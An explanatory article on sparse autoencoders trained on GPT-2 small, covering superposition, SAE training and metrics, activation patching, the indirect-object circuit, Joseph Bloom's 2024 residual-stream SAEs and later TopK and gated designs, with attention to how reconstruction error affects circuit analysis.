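# Sparse autoencoders in GPT-2 small: finding features, and how reconstruction error affects circuit analysis

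## GPT-2 small, sparse autoencoders and circuit analysis

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that approximates the internal activations of a larger one as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how trained networks compute their outputs, use SAEs because people can often label the individual directions, which they can seldom do for individual neurons. The difference between an activation and its approximation is called the reconstruction error, and later parts of the model may depend on it. This matters most in circuit analysis, where a researcher picks one behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name, and traces the internal parts that produce it. Much of the work on this problem has used GPT-2 small, a small language model.

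### The model

GPT-2 small is a language model with 124 million parameters that OpenAI released in 2019. Its input is text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every position, it produces a score, called a logit, for each token that might come next, and a softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

Inside the model, each position has a vector of 768 numbers. The vector starts as the sum of a token embedding and a position embedding, then passes through 12 layers, each with an attention block of 12 heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). The attention block and the MLP each compute an output from the vector and add it back to the vector. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, a normalisation step and a final matrix turn the vector into logits.

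An attention head moves information between positions. At each position, it computes a set of weights, called the attention pattern, over the current and earlier positions, and copies a transformed version of the information at the positions with high weights. The head sets these weights by comparing a "query" from the receiving position with "keys" from those positions, and the "values" determine what it copies. An MLP processes each position separately, using 3,072 neurons in each layer of GPT-2 small.

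*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats the residual stream as a communication channel, since it does no processing itself and all layers pass information through it. Because blocks only add to the stream, a researcher can split the vector at any point into the contributions of earlier blocks and follow each one forward. Linearity also means that rotating the stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged, so the 768 coordinates have no particular meaning individually.

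GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards. Researchers settled on it partly because its weights are public and it runs on almost any machine, and partly because results on one model accumulate. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) compares detailed work on a single model to the use of model organisms in biology, where close study of one species yields discoveries that hold beyond it. Researchers have since identified several of the model's mechanisms. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) tests interpretability methods against published circuits for three behaviours: identifying indirect objects, completing acronyms, and "greater-than", which is completing a span of years with a later year. *MechRL* (2026) trains one circuit-finding policy over twelve of the model's behaviours, and *What Survives Distillation?* (2026) starts from two of the known circuits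 to compare GPT-2 with a six-layer distilled copy. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examines OpenAI's original alongside five GPT-2-small models that a Stanford research centre trained from different random seeds.

Findings about GPT-2 small may not hold for GPT-2 medium. In a preliminary study of the larger model, Wang and colleagues again found a sparse set of heads acting directly on the output, but not all of them attended to the names in the sentence, which suggested a more complicated mechanism.

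### Why single neurons are hard to read

Most neurons in language models are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to a mixture of different inputs. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a one-layer transformer that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Neurons like this are hard to use as units of study, because knowing that one is active doesn't tell us much about what the model is computing.

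The alternative starts from the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent properties of their input as directions in activation space. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, divide it into decomposability (an activation breaks up into features that make sense independently) and linearity (each feature has a direction). If features with directions d₁ and d₂ are present with strengths a₁ and a₂, the activation is a₁d₁ + a₂d₂. A feature can be a complicated function of the text, because only the step from feature strengths to the activation vector has to be linear. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) states the hypothesis in the same additive form, with a hidden state equal to a sum of concept embeddings. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the name covers a family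 of hypotheses, which differ over which representations count as the same. SAEs assume a fairly strong version, in which only a few features are present at once, each with a non-negative strength.

A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably represents many more features than that. Representing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. It is possible because the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. These directions can overlap slightly, which causes interference, meaning that a readout along one feature's direction also picks up a little of every overlapping feature that is active. If features are rare, they seldom coincide, and a nonlinearity can filter out the small amount of noise that remains. Elhage, Hume and colleagues demonstrated superposition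 in a toy network with five features and two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When features were absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon.

Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that this happens even with perpendicular features if the feature directions do not line up with the neuron axes. Bricken and colleagues show another way it can happen. In their example, one on/off neuron must serve four equally likely, mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. The average loss is ¾ ln 3 (about 0.82) if the neuron fires for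 only one feature and ln 2 (about 0.69) if it fires for two, so training favours the polysemantic neuron. Whatever the cause, a researcher who wants interpretable units has to look for directions other than the neurons, without knowing the true ones in advance.

### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE estimates such a list from data. As *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) stresses, the method needs only unlabelled activations, which a researcher collects by running the model over ordinary text, and far less computing power than training the model itself. Let x be one activation vector, for instance the 768 numbers of the residual stream after some layer. In the notation of Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, the SAE computes

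f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The vector f holds one number for each feature in the dictionary. The ReLU function sets negative values to zero, so each feature is either absent or has a positive strength. Each column of W_dec is a feature's direction dᵢ, with its length fixed at 1. The reconstruction x̂ is b_dec + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where most terms are zero. The dictionary usually has many more features than the activation has dimensions. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on a layer with 512 neurons, using 8 billion recorded activations.

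Training minimises, over many activations,

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + …)

where the squared-error term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the L1 term, the sum of the feature strengths, rewards using few features weakly. Without the penalty, as Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, explain, the SAE could reproduce its input without separating anything. A larger λ gives a sparser description and a worse reconstruction. (Other designs drop the penalty for a hard rule, such as TopK, which keeps the k features with the largest scores.)

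An SAE's encoder is deliberately weak. It is one matrix followed by a ReLU, with about the same power as an MLP layer. Finding the best sparse combination of given directions is a hard computational problem, and better algorithms for it exist, but Bricken and colleagues worried that these might recover features that the model itself cannot read from its activations.

The loss has no term for how the model later uses x, so a given amount of squared error counts the same whether or not later layers read the direction it lies in. Bricken and colleagues saw an advantage in this: because a feature's downstream effects play no part in training the SAE, they can serve as an independent check that the feature matters to the model's computation. But training also gives no priority to reconstructing the parts of x that matter most for behaviour.

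What the SAE misses is the reconstruction error ε = x − x̂, so that

x = x̂ + ε

holds exactly, by definition. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) puts the error at 1–15% of the variance of x for its own SAEs, and calls that "relatively significant". The identity lets a researcher keep ε in the analysis as a component in its own right, instead of dropping it.

### Measuring an SAE

L0, the average number of features active per token, measures sparsity. The most direct measure of reconstruction accuracy is the fraction of variance unexplained, which is the total squared error Σ‖x − x̂‖² over a set of activations divided by their total squared distance from their mean. Explained variance is one minus this fraction.

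Both consider only the activation itself, not its effect on the rest of the model. To measure how the reconstruction error affects the model, a researcher splices in the SAE by running the model up to the chosen point, replacing x with x̂, and letting the model continue. This usually raises the model's cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log of the probability it gives to the token that actually came next. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a loss of 3.958 nats (units of the natural logarithm) for GPT-2 and an increase of 0.081 after splicing in a standard SAE, which means the typical probability of the correct token fell by about 8%.

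Many papers report such a rise as loss recovered. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) defines it as

1 − (CE(SAE) − CE(original)) / (CE(zero) − CE(original))

where CE(zero) is the loss when a vector of zeros takes the place of x. An SAE that always outputs zeros scores 0%, and a perfect one scores 100%. The scale is generous, because wiping out an activation can do enormous damage. If zeroing left GPT-2 guessing uniformly among its 50,257 tokens, its loss would be about 10.8 nats, and an added cost of 0.081 would count as 98.8% recovered. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports 98.2% for a dictionary of 16 million features, but proposes a different yardstick, the amount of pretraining compute that would give a language model the same loss as the spliced one.

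KL divergence compares the model's whole prediction before and after the splice. If P(t) is the original probability of token t and Q(t) the changed one, the divergence is the sum over all tokens of P(t) log(P(t)/Q(t)). It is zero only when the two predictions are identical. The cross-entropy loss depends only on the probability of the actual next token at each position, so it can stay the same or improve while the rest of the prediction changes.

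None of these numbers is enough to determine whether an SAE is good for understanding the model. *SAEBench* (2025) calls the trade-off between sparsity and accuracy "necessary but not sufficient" for judging one, and Bricken and colleagues looked for a single satisfactory metric but did not find one. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 result that SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting points score close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. Circuit analysis adds a further difficulty because loss and KL divergence are averages over ordinary text, and a circuit may concern one narrow kind of sentence that hardly affects the average.

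### Circuits and how researchers test them

A model's computation forms a graph. The nodes are parts of the model, which may be attention heads, MLPs, neurons or SAE features, and the edges are the connections through which one part affects another. A circuit is a subgraph that accounts for some behaviour. To test a proposed circuit, researchers disable everything outside it and check whether the behaviour remains.

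Ablation means disabling a part of the model. The crude version sets the part's output to zero. Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts rely on the average output as a constant offset, which makes zero an unusual value. They used mean ablation, which replaces the part's output with its average over a reference set of prompts. This removes whatever varies across the set and keeps whatever is constant, so the choice of reference set determines what the experiment tests.

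Activation patching is more targeted. The model runs on two prompts that differ in one respect, and the researcher copies a single activation from one run into the other. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda uses a clean prompt in which John and Mary go to the store and the text ends at "John gave the bag to". The corrupted prompt changes this second "John" to "Mary", so the right answer changes from "Mary" to "John". The researcher saves all activations from the clean run, starts the corrupted run, overwrites the residual stream at one layer and position with its clean value, and lets the run finish. If the answer flips back to "Mary", that activation is sufficient to carry the difference between the prompts. In GPT-2 small, patching is effective at the second "John" in early layers and at the final word in late layers, with a sharp switch at layers 7 and 8.

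Patching in the other direction, from corrupted to clean, tests whether an activation is necessary, and the two tests can disagree. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this with logic gates. If a component C needs both A and B, restoring A alone has no effect, while corrupting A alone breaks the behaviour. If either A or B is enough, corrupting A alone has no effect, because B is still enough. Real models contain both arrangements. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that varying the metric and the corrupted prompt could also lead to different conclusions about the same model. Path patching is a finer version that lets the change reach only one chosen downstream part, which separates a direct effect from one that passes through other heads.

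Each patch needs its own run of the model, and this becomes expensive when the candidates are thousands of features at every position. Attribution replaces the experiment with a first-order estimate. Let m be the output of interest and g its gradient with respect to the activation x, a vector that says how much m would change for a tiny change in each coordinate of x. Then

change in m ≈ g · (x_new − x_old)

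Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effect of every patch at once. Nanda estimates that this reduces computation about 30,000-fold compared with patching each head at each position in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2, on a 100-token prompt. The estimate is reasonably accurate for small changes, such as swapping one head's output, but poor for large ones, such as swapping the whole residual stream. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) identifies two kinds of failure that make important components look unimportant. This is a worse mistake than making unimportant components look important, because people use the method to decide what to examine next.

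The formula also applies to SAEs. Removing feature i changes x by −fᵢdᵢ, so the feature's estimated contribution to the output is fᵢ(g · dᵢ). By the same rule, the reconstruction error's estimated contribution is g · ε.

### The indirect-object task

Indirect object identification (IOI) is the task of completing a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary". The name that appears once is the indirect object, and the repeated name is the subject. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) lists reasons the task suits GPT-2 small: the answer is a single token; templates control the names, places and word order; results can be compared with existing work; and the model gets some prompts right and others wrong.

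Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 templates and scored the model by logit difference, the logit of the indirect object minus that of the subject. Across 100,000 prompts, the difference averaged 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1 for "Mary" over "John", and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. They used path patching, working backwards from the output, to find a circuit of 26 heads. The table lists each head by layer and number, counting from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9. Brackets mark heads that show the same behaviour less clearly.

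| Class | Heads | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 3.0, (0.10) | At the second "John", attend to the first |
| Induction | 5.5, 6.9, (5.8, 5.9) | At the second "John", attend to the word after the first |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the final word, turn the name movers away from "John" |
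| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the final word, attend to a name and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Push against the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 9.0 and 9.7; 10.1, 10.2, 10.6 and 10.10; 11.2 and 11.9 | Take over if the name movers fail |

The circuit's main pathway works by elimination. At the second "John", duplicate-token and induction heads detect that the name has occurred before. S-inhibition heads carry that information to the final word, where it changes the name movers' queries so that they attend less to "John". The name movers then copy the remaining name, "Mary".

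The S-inhibition heads send two signals, one about which name occurred twice and one about where it first appeared. Wang and colleagues separated them by patching in activations from prompts that kept one signal and altered the other. The resulting logit differences were close to 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name, where each variable is 1 if its signal is intact and −1 if it is reversed, and name is 0 if its signal comes from an unrelated name. Position thus affects the logit difference more than the name does. With both signals reversed, the logit difference fell to −3.16, so the model favored "John" over "Mary" by about as much as it had originally favored "Mary" over "John".

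The circuit is good but incomplete. It keeps 87% of the full model's logit difference when everything outside it is mean-ablated. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers in the full model, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They had expected the behaviour to collapse, and the surprise led them to discover the backup heads. A targeted search then found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model differently, by as much as 3.09 in logit difference. The circuit also leaves out the MLPs. Removing any single MLP except the first does little harm, but removing all the later ones together destroys the behaviour.

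Attention heads are also coarse units. We can know that head 7.9 passes on a signal about position without knowing which direction in its output holds that signal. SAE features could identify the direction, provided the signal is in the reconstruction x̂ and not in the error ε.

### A small error with a large effect

A two-dimensional example shows how that condition can fail. Suppose the activation is x = (3, 1) and an SAE has two feature directions, d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8). The SAE has no biases, scores each feature by its dot product with x, and keeps only the top-scoring feature. The scores are 3 for d₁ and 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6 for d₂, so the SAE keeps d₁. The reconstruction is x̂ = (3, 0), and the error is ε = (0, 1).

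The squared length of x is 10 and that of the error is 1. By the measure that SAE training uses, the error accounts for 10% of the activation, which is within the range that *Sparse Feature Circuits* reports for real SAEs. Suppose the output of interest is a weighted sum of x's components, with weights w = (1, 2). The full activation gives 3 + 2 = 5, of which the reconstruction contributes 3 and the error contributes 2, so the error accounts for 40% of the output.

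In general, the error's share of a linear output is

(w · ε) / (w · x) = (‖ε‖ / ‖x‖) × (cos(w, ε) / cos(w, x))

The first factor is the relative length of the error, here √0.1 or about 0.32, which is well above the 10% obtained from squared lengths. The second, about 1.26 here, compares how closely the error and the full activation align with w. SAE training reduces the first factor without accounting for the second. In a real circuit, w would be the gradient of something like the logit difference between "Mary" and "John". This is one direction among 768, and there is no particular reason to expect an SAE trained on ordinary text to be accurate along it. With weights (0, 1), the error in the example would account for the entire output. With weights (1, −2), the true output is 1 but the reconstruction gives 3, because it omits the error's contribution of −2.

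The error also distorts the measured contributions of the features that remain. Suppose the model built x from both directions. The only combination that gives x is 2.25d₁ + 1.25d₂. With weights (1, 2), the first feature then contributes 2.25 to the output and the second contributes 2.75, more than half of the total. In the SAE's decomposition, the first feature contributes 3 and the second is missing.

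## Sparse autoencoders for every residual-stream layer of GPT-2 small

In February 2024, the independent researcher Joseph Bloom released twelve SAEs for GPT-2 small, one for the residual stream at the input to each layer. The accompanying post, *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (Bloom, 2024), gives the training recipe and results. OpenAI and Apollo Research have since published SAEs for the same model. In May 2026, *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, which uses Bloom's layer-8 SAE, still called his set the "de-facto reference release".

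### The training recipe

Each SAE has 24,576 features, or 32 times the 768 dimensions of the residual stream. Bloom trained each one on 300 million tokens of OpenWebText, a public re-creation of the web text on which OpenAI trained GPT-2. GPT-2 small processed the text in sequences of 128 tokens, and its activations went into a buffer that held about 500,000 of them. Whenever training had used half the buffer, the code refilled and reshuffled it so that a batch would contain few activations from the same text.

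The loss was the squared error plus an L1 penalty with a coefficient λ of 8 × 10⁻⁵. The coefficient is small partly because the code averages the squared error over the 768 coordinates. If the code summed over the coordinates, as in the formula given earlier, the equivalent coefficient would be 768 times larger, or about 0.06. The learning rate was 4 × 10⁻⁴ after a gradual warm-up.

Bloom initialized the decoder bias b_dec at the geometric median of the activations, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. A few extreme activations move the geometric median less than they move the mean. Bloom chose it because the trained bias in some earlier SAEs had ended up closer to the geometric median than to the mean. This initialization also seemed to prevent dense features, which fire on more than about one token in 100. Dense features greatly improve reconstruction but are usually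 uninterpretable, and they had made the statistics from earlier runs look deceptively good.

Training one SAE took about 3 hours. Shortly before, Bloom had needed 20 hours to train an SAE with 50,000 features on a billion tokens.

### Dead features and ghost gradients

A dead feature never fires. The ReLU function is flat below zero, so a feature whose score is negative on every token receives no gradient, and ordinary training can't easily revive it. Weakening the sparsity penalty leaves fewer dead features but produces more dense ones. An older remedy, resampling, periodically resets the dead features, but the loss jumps each time and training takes longer.

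Bloom instead used ghost gradients, a method from Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), published the month before. It adds a term to the loss as follows:

1. The SAE runs as usual, leaving the error ε.
2. The dead features run again on their own, with an exponential function in place of the ReLU.
3. The code scales their combined output to half the length of ε.
4. The squared difference between ε and this output, rescaled to the size of the ordinary reconstruction loss, becomes the extra term.

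The extra term pushes dead features to reconstruct what the live ones miss. The exponential eᶻ is positive and increases with a feature's score z even when z is negative, so a dead feature always has a gradient that can raise z.

Bloom's code computed the exponential of ReLU(z) instead. For a dead feature, z is negative, so ReLU(z) is 0 and the exponential is always 1. The gradient with respect to z is therefore zero, and the extra term can't push the feature's encoder weights towards firing. A reader noticed the error within a day of the post. Bloom investigated and found that later layers had few dead features because their dictionaries were smaller. Bloom had halved the dictionary size after ghost gradients seemed to be working, and a smaller dictionary has fewer dead features anyway. A correct implementation reduced the number further.

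Anthropic also soon stopped using ghost gradients. It found a bug in its code that had marked every feature as dead at the start of training. By April 2024, it was using neither ghost gradients nor resampling, because fewer than 1% of its features were dead at the end of training.

### Results by layer

The unmodified model had a loss of about 3.3 nats on this text. The last column gives the loss after splicing in one SAE at the layer's input. At layer 0, that input is the embeddings.

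| Layer | L0 | Explained variance | Features alive | Loss with SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.2 | 99.2% | 80.0% | 3.32 |
| 1 | 14.7 | 98.4% | 83.4% | 3.33 |
| 2 | 18.8 | 98.1% | 80.0% | 3.37 |
| 3 | 25.8 | 97.0% | 86.3% | 3.48 |
| 4 | 33.1 | 95.8% | 97.7% | 3.44 |
| 5 | 43.6 | 94.9% | 99.7% | 3.45 |
| 6 | 49.7 | 93.9% | 100% | 3.44 |
| 7 | 57.3 | 93.1% | 100% | 3.45 |
| 8 | 65.5 | 92.6% | 100% | 3.45 |
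| 9 | 71.1 | 92.1% | 100% | 3.45 |
| 10 | 53.8 | 91.1% | 100% | 3.52 |
| 11 | 59.2 | 93.3% | 100% | 3.57 |

A loss increase of 0.15 nats, which is common in the middle layers, means the typical probability of the correct token fell by about 14%. At layer 11, it fell by about 24%.

The size of an SAE's reconstruction error poorly predicts how much it degrades the model's performance. The layer-3 SAE leaves 3% of the variance unexplained and the layer-9 SAE leaves 8%, but splicing in the layer-3 SAE degrades performance slightly more.

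Later layers use more features per token but still have worse reconstructions. This may be because they represent more features than a dictionary of fixed size can cover. Georg Lang suggested to Bloom that the training loss was also responsible. Activations get longer in later layers, and doubling an activation's length quadruples its squared error but only doubles the L1 penalty, so the same λ would enforce sparsity less strongly. This would explain the higher L0, though not the worse reconstruction. However, another reader pointed out that the code divides the squared error by the length of the activation (measured from the mean). If so, both terms grow at the same rate, and Lang's suggestion may not explain the higher L0 either.

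### What a feature looks like

Anyone can browse these features on Neuronpedia, a website run by the engineer Johnny Lin, who began uploading them soon after the release. Each feature has a dashboard with the texts on which it fires most strongly, its density (the share of tokens on which it fires), and the tokens whose logits its direction most directly raises or lowers. For Bloom's SAEs, the dashboards use 24,576 stretches of text, or about 3.1 million tokens.

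Feature 3 in layer 2 fires on 0.04% of tokens. The tokens it promotes include "Barack", "Lyndon" and "Dwight". Neuronpedia gives it three automatic labels, each from a different language model: mentions of political figures, particularly presidents; mentions of the word "President"; and the title "President" before a proper name. The feature should fire on a sentence about Angela Merkel if the first label is right, but not if the third is.

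Layer 5 has at least two features for *Star Wars*. According to Neuronpedia, feature 1681 promotes "Kenobi", "Awakens" and "trilogy", which suggests it relates to the films as a franchise, while feature 23 promotes "lightsaber", "Jedi" and "robes". GPT-3.5 gave the two features nearly the same label, but GPT-4o mini identified feature 23 as being about the Jedi.

Some labels are probably wrong. Neuronpedia lists two model-written labels for feature 17,426 in layer 5, "celestial body-related terms" and one about the Apollo space programme. But the tokens the feature promotes include "Creed", "Theater" and "Brewery" as well as "ollo", the end of "Apollo". Apollo Creed is a boxer in the *Rocky* films and the Apollo Theater is in New York, so the feature more likely responds to the name, whatever it refers to. Dense features are even harder to label. One in layer 2 fires on 7.8% of tokens, and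 Neuronpedia has one label for it about research methods and another about medical and psychological conditions.

Most of these labels come from a method that OpenAI developed for GPT-2's neurons and Lin adapted as Neuronpedia's *oai_token-act-pair*. A language model receives excerpts with the feature's activation beside each token and writes a short description of what the feature responds to. A model then uses the description to predict the feature's activations on a text, and the description's score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations (*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, 2024). In OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, the vast majority of descriptions scored poorly. When Neuronpedia relaunched as a site for SAEs, *Announcing Neuronpedia* (2024) described its automatic labels as "not currently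 amazing".

A more basic limitation for circuit analysis is that the labels describe what makes a feature fire, not what it does to the output. Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, gives an example from another model, Gemma 2. The older method labelled one feature "citation numbers", but the token after its strongest activation was always "8". Lin's newer method also shows the labelling model the tokens the feature promotes and the tokens that come next, and it labelled the feature "say 8".

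### Is an increase of 0.3 nats small?

Bloom called the reconstruction scores "pretty good" because the loss stayed below 3.6. A commenter objected that a 0.3-nat increase in loss is roughly the difference between Pythia 2.8B and Pythia 410M, a language model with nearly seven times fewer parameters. That increase also came from a single SAE, and errors from SAEs at several layers might add up or compound.

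One commenter thought the comparison was probably about right but not exact, because Pythia's loss was measured on different text with a different tokenizer. There is also no smaller GPT-2 to compare with. Bloom accepted the objection, proposed changing the claim to "pretty good as compared to our previous results", and was bothered that SAEs did not do better. Bloom also compared SAEs to DNA sequencing, where one or two wrong letters can kill a bacterium that receives the sequence. By this analogy, a fairly accurate measurement could still cause a large error downstream.

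The usual score, loss recovered, makes such damage hard to see. Suppose a model has a loss of 2, which rises to 3 with the SAE and to 13 with the activation set to zero. The loss recovered is

1 − (3 − 2) / (13 − 2) = 10/11 ≈ 91%

But the typical probability of the correct token has fallen from e⁻² (13.5%) to e⁻³ (5%), so the model is much worse. The score is high because zeroing the residual stream destroys everything the model has computed up to that point. Zeroing one MLP's output does much less damage. If that raised the loss only from 2 to 2.1, an SAE for that MLP would have to add less than 0.01 nats to score 91%. In the training report for the GPT-2 SAEs, *GPT2 Small Residual Stream Sparse AutoEncoders*, Bloom warns that the score "inflates the apparent quality" for this reason. Even the layer-11 SAE would score 96% if the zero point were the loss from uniform guessing, 10.8 nats.

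The discussion under Bloom's post then turned to whether the loss matters for explaining a narrow task. One participant argued that it need not, since nobody intends to use the spliced model as a language model. The original critic replied that if the features can't reproduce the model's behaviour on ordinary text, they may not be the variables the model computes with. On a narrow enough set of inputs, almost any decomposition reconstructs the activations well. For a single token, for example, one could call the whole activation vector a "feature" and get a perfect but worthless explanation. The other side answered that the published account of the IOI circuit covers a narrow task and still generalises fairly well, for example by predicting inputs that confuse the model.

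The IOI example shows that narrow explanations can be informative, but it supports SAEs less than it seems to. Wang and colleagues built their circuit from attention heads, which are exact parts of the model and so introduce no reconstruction error, unlike SAE features.

A small experiment in the same discussion suggests that the number of SAE features a task needs can vary between prompts. A participant kept only the k strongest features in an SAE's reconstruction and checked which tokens the next attention head attended to. Three features were enough for the head to attend to "Mary" instead of "John", as it did in the original model. When "Martha" replaced "John", the head needed more features. The weaker features may therefore carry finer distinctions, such as the difference between two similar names.

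### Longer texts and benchmarks

Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, tried to replicate Bloom's results and got much worse ones. With the layer-1 SAE spliced in, Marks measured a loss of 6.45 on OpenWebText, compared with the 3.33 Bloom had reported. Logan Riggs traced the discrepancy to text length. Bloom had evaluated the SAEs on stretches of 128 tokens, the length used in training, while Marks had used longer ones. Marks reproduced Bloom's results after limiting the length to 128 tokens.

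Anders and Bloom (2024), in *Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations using Sparse Autoencoders*, tested the SAEs on 100,000 tokens in contexts of 1,024. Up to position 128, the SAEs behaved as expected. At later positions, the number of active features, the reconstruction error and the loss all rose sharply, most of all in the early layers. This is probably partly because GPT-2 learns a separate embedding for each position, and the SAEs were trained only on the first 128 positions. In the comments, one of the researchers thought this explained most of the failure at layer 0. But the position embedding is only a small part of the activation in later layers, so it may not explain the failures there.

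Anders and Bloom also measured accuracy on tasks with a known answer. On Lambada, where the model has to predict the last word of a passage, GPT-2 small got 26.6% of 1,000 passages right. Splicing in an early-layer SAE barely changed this, but late-layer SAEs reduced it appreciably. The layer-10 and layer-11 SAEs gave about the same loss on these passages, yet accuracy was lower with layer 11. On some passages, the correct word became less probable but still became the model's top prediction, because the previous top prediction lost even more probability. The same SAE could help on one passage and hurt on another, with no clear pattern across layers.

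The Children's Book Test showed the opposite trend. Each question has 20 sentences of context followed by a sentence with a missing word. The unmodified model got 41.9% of 1,000 questions right. Accuracy fell to about 0% with early-layer SAEs and to roughly two-thirds of the original with later ones. These contexts are longer than the SAEs' training texts, so the result is consistent with the failure at late positions.

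Anders and Bloom also replaced the activations at one layer and applied the SAEs of later layers to the result. The later SAEs usually had larger errors and more active features than on the unmodified model, and the layer-9 SAE got worse whichever earlier layer they replaced. The effects in Bloom's table therefore can't simply be added together, which matters for circuit analysis because it often needs SAEs at several layers at once. Anders and Bloom did not test a known circuit such as IOI, but IOI prompts, which have about 15 to 25 tokens in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, are short enough to avoid the problem with long texts.

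## How the sparsity setting changes the features and the error

Bloom trained all twelve SAEs with the same dictionary size and the same L1 penalty. Changing either, or replacing the penalty with another rule, changes which features an SAE learns and what its reconstruction error contains.

### Shrinkage under the L1 penalty

Ideally, the training loss would penalise L0 itself, but L0 is a count that jumps when a feature switches on and is otherwise constant, so it has no useful gradient. Penalising L1 instead works, but it makes the SAE underestimate the strength of every feature, an effect called shrinkage.

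Suppose an activation contains one feature with a unit-length direction d and true strength a, so x = ad. If the SAE has the right direction and gives it strength f, the loss is

(a − f)² + λf

The derivative with respect to f is −2(a − f) + λ, which is zero when

f = a − λ/2

With a true strength of a = 2 and λ = 0.4, the SAE's output is f = 1.8. For a feature with a true strength below 0.2, f would have to be negative, which the ReLU prevents, so the output is 0. Every feature that remains is reduced by the same 0.2, so weaker features lose a larger share of their strength. For example, a feature with a true strength of 0.4 loses half of it.

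The missing 0.2d goes into the reconstruction error, so some of the error of an L1-trained SAE comes from features that the SAE detects but assigns too little strength. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* kept the decoder and the set of active features fixed, and searched for the non-negative strengths that gave the best reconstruction. In SAEs trained with the L1 penalty, the strengths rose on average. This improved the reconstruction and the loss after splicing, but the SAEs still did worse than ones trained without the penalty, so shrinkage can't be the only problem.

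### Gated, TopK and BatchTopK SAEs

An SAE's encoder has to decide which features are present and estimate how strong they are. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* points out that the L1 penalty is needed only for the first job and distorts the second. A gated SAE therefore splits the encoder in two. In the notation used earlier, the equations in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) are

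gate = W_gate(x − b_dec) + b_gate

f = 1[gate > 0] × ReLU(W_mag(x − b_dec) + b_mag)

where 1[gate > 0] is 1 for features whose gate value is positive and 0 for the rest. The L1 penalty applies to the positive gate values and not to f, so it no longer pulls the strengths towards zero. The on/off step has no useful gradient, so the loss has an extra term that trains the gate values to reconstruct x by themselves. This term uses a frozen copy of the decoder, which stops it from affecting the feature directions.

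TopK limits the number of active features to k, so it needs no penalty and the main loss is just the squared error. The researcher sets L0 directly by choosing k, instead of trying values of λ until L0 comes out right. OpenAI trained TopK SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, using contexts of 64 tokens and rescaling every activation to length 1. Neuronpedia's *GPT2-Small* page lists a public set from June 2024, which also includes SAEs for the attention outputs.

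With 131,072 features on GPT-2 small, TopK SAEs raised the model's loss less than ReLU SAEs with the same L0. They also raised it less than ReLU SAEs with the same squared error.

A drawback of TopK is that reconstruction can suffer when k is raised after training. When the OpenAI team did this, reconstruction improved slightly just above the original k and then got substantially worse, which they described as a sort of overfitting to k. Training on a weighted sum of the losses at k and 4k fixed this but made reconstruction at k itself slightly worse.

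TopK also gives every token exactly k features, however simple or complicated the token is. BatchTopK relaxes this by keeping an average of k features per token across a batch. Suppose k is 2 and the batch has two tokens, one with feature scores of 5, 4 and 3 and the other with 2, 1 and 0.5. TopK keeps 5 and 4 for the first token and 2 and 1 for the second. BatchTopK keeps the four largest scores overall, so the first token gets three features and the second gets one. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains that after training, a fixed threshold estimated from the training batches replaces the ranking, so a token's features no longer depend on the rest of the batch.

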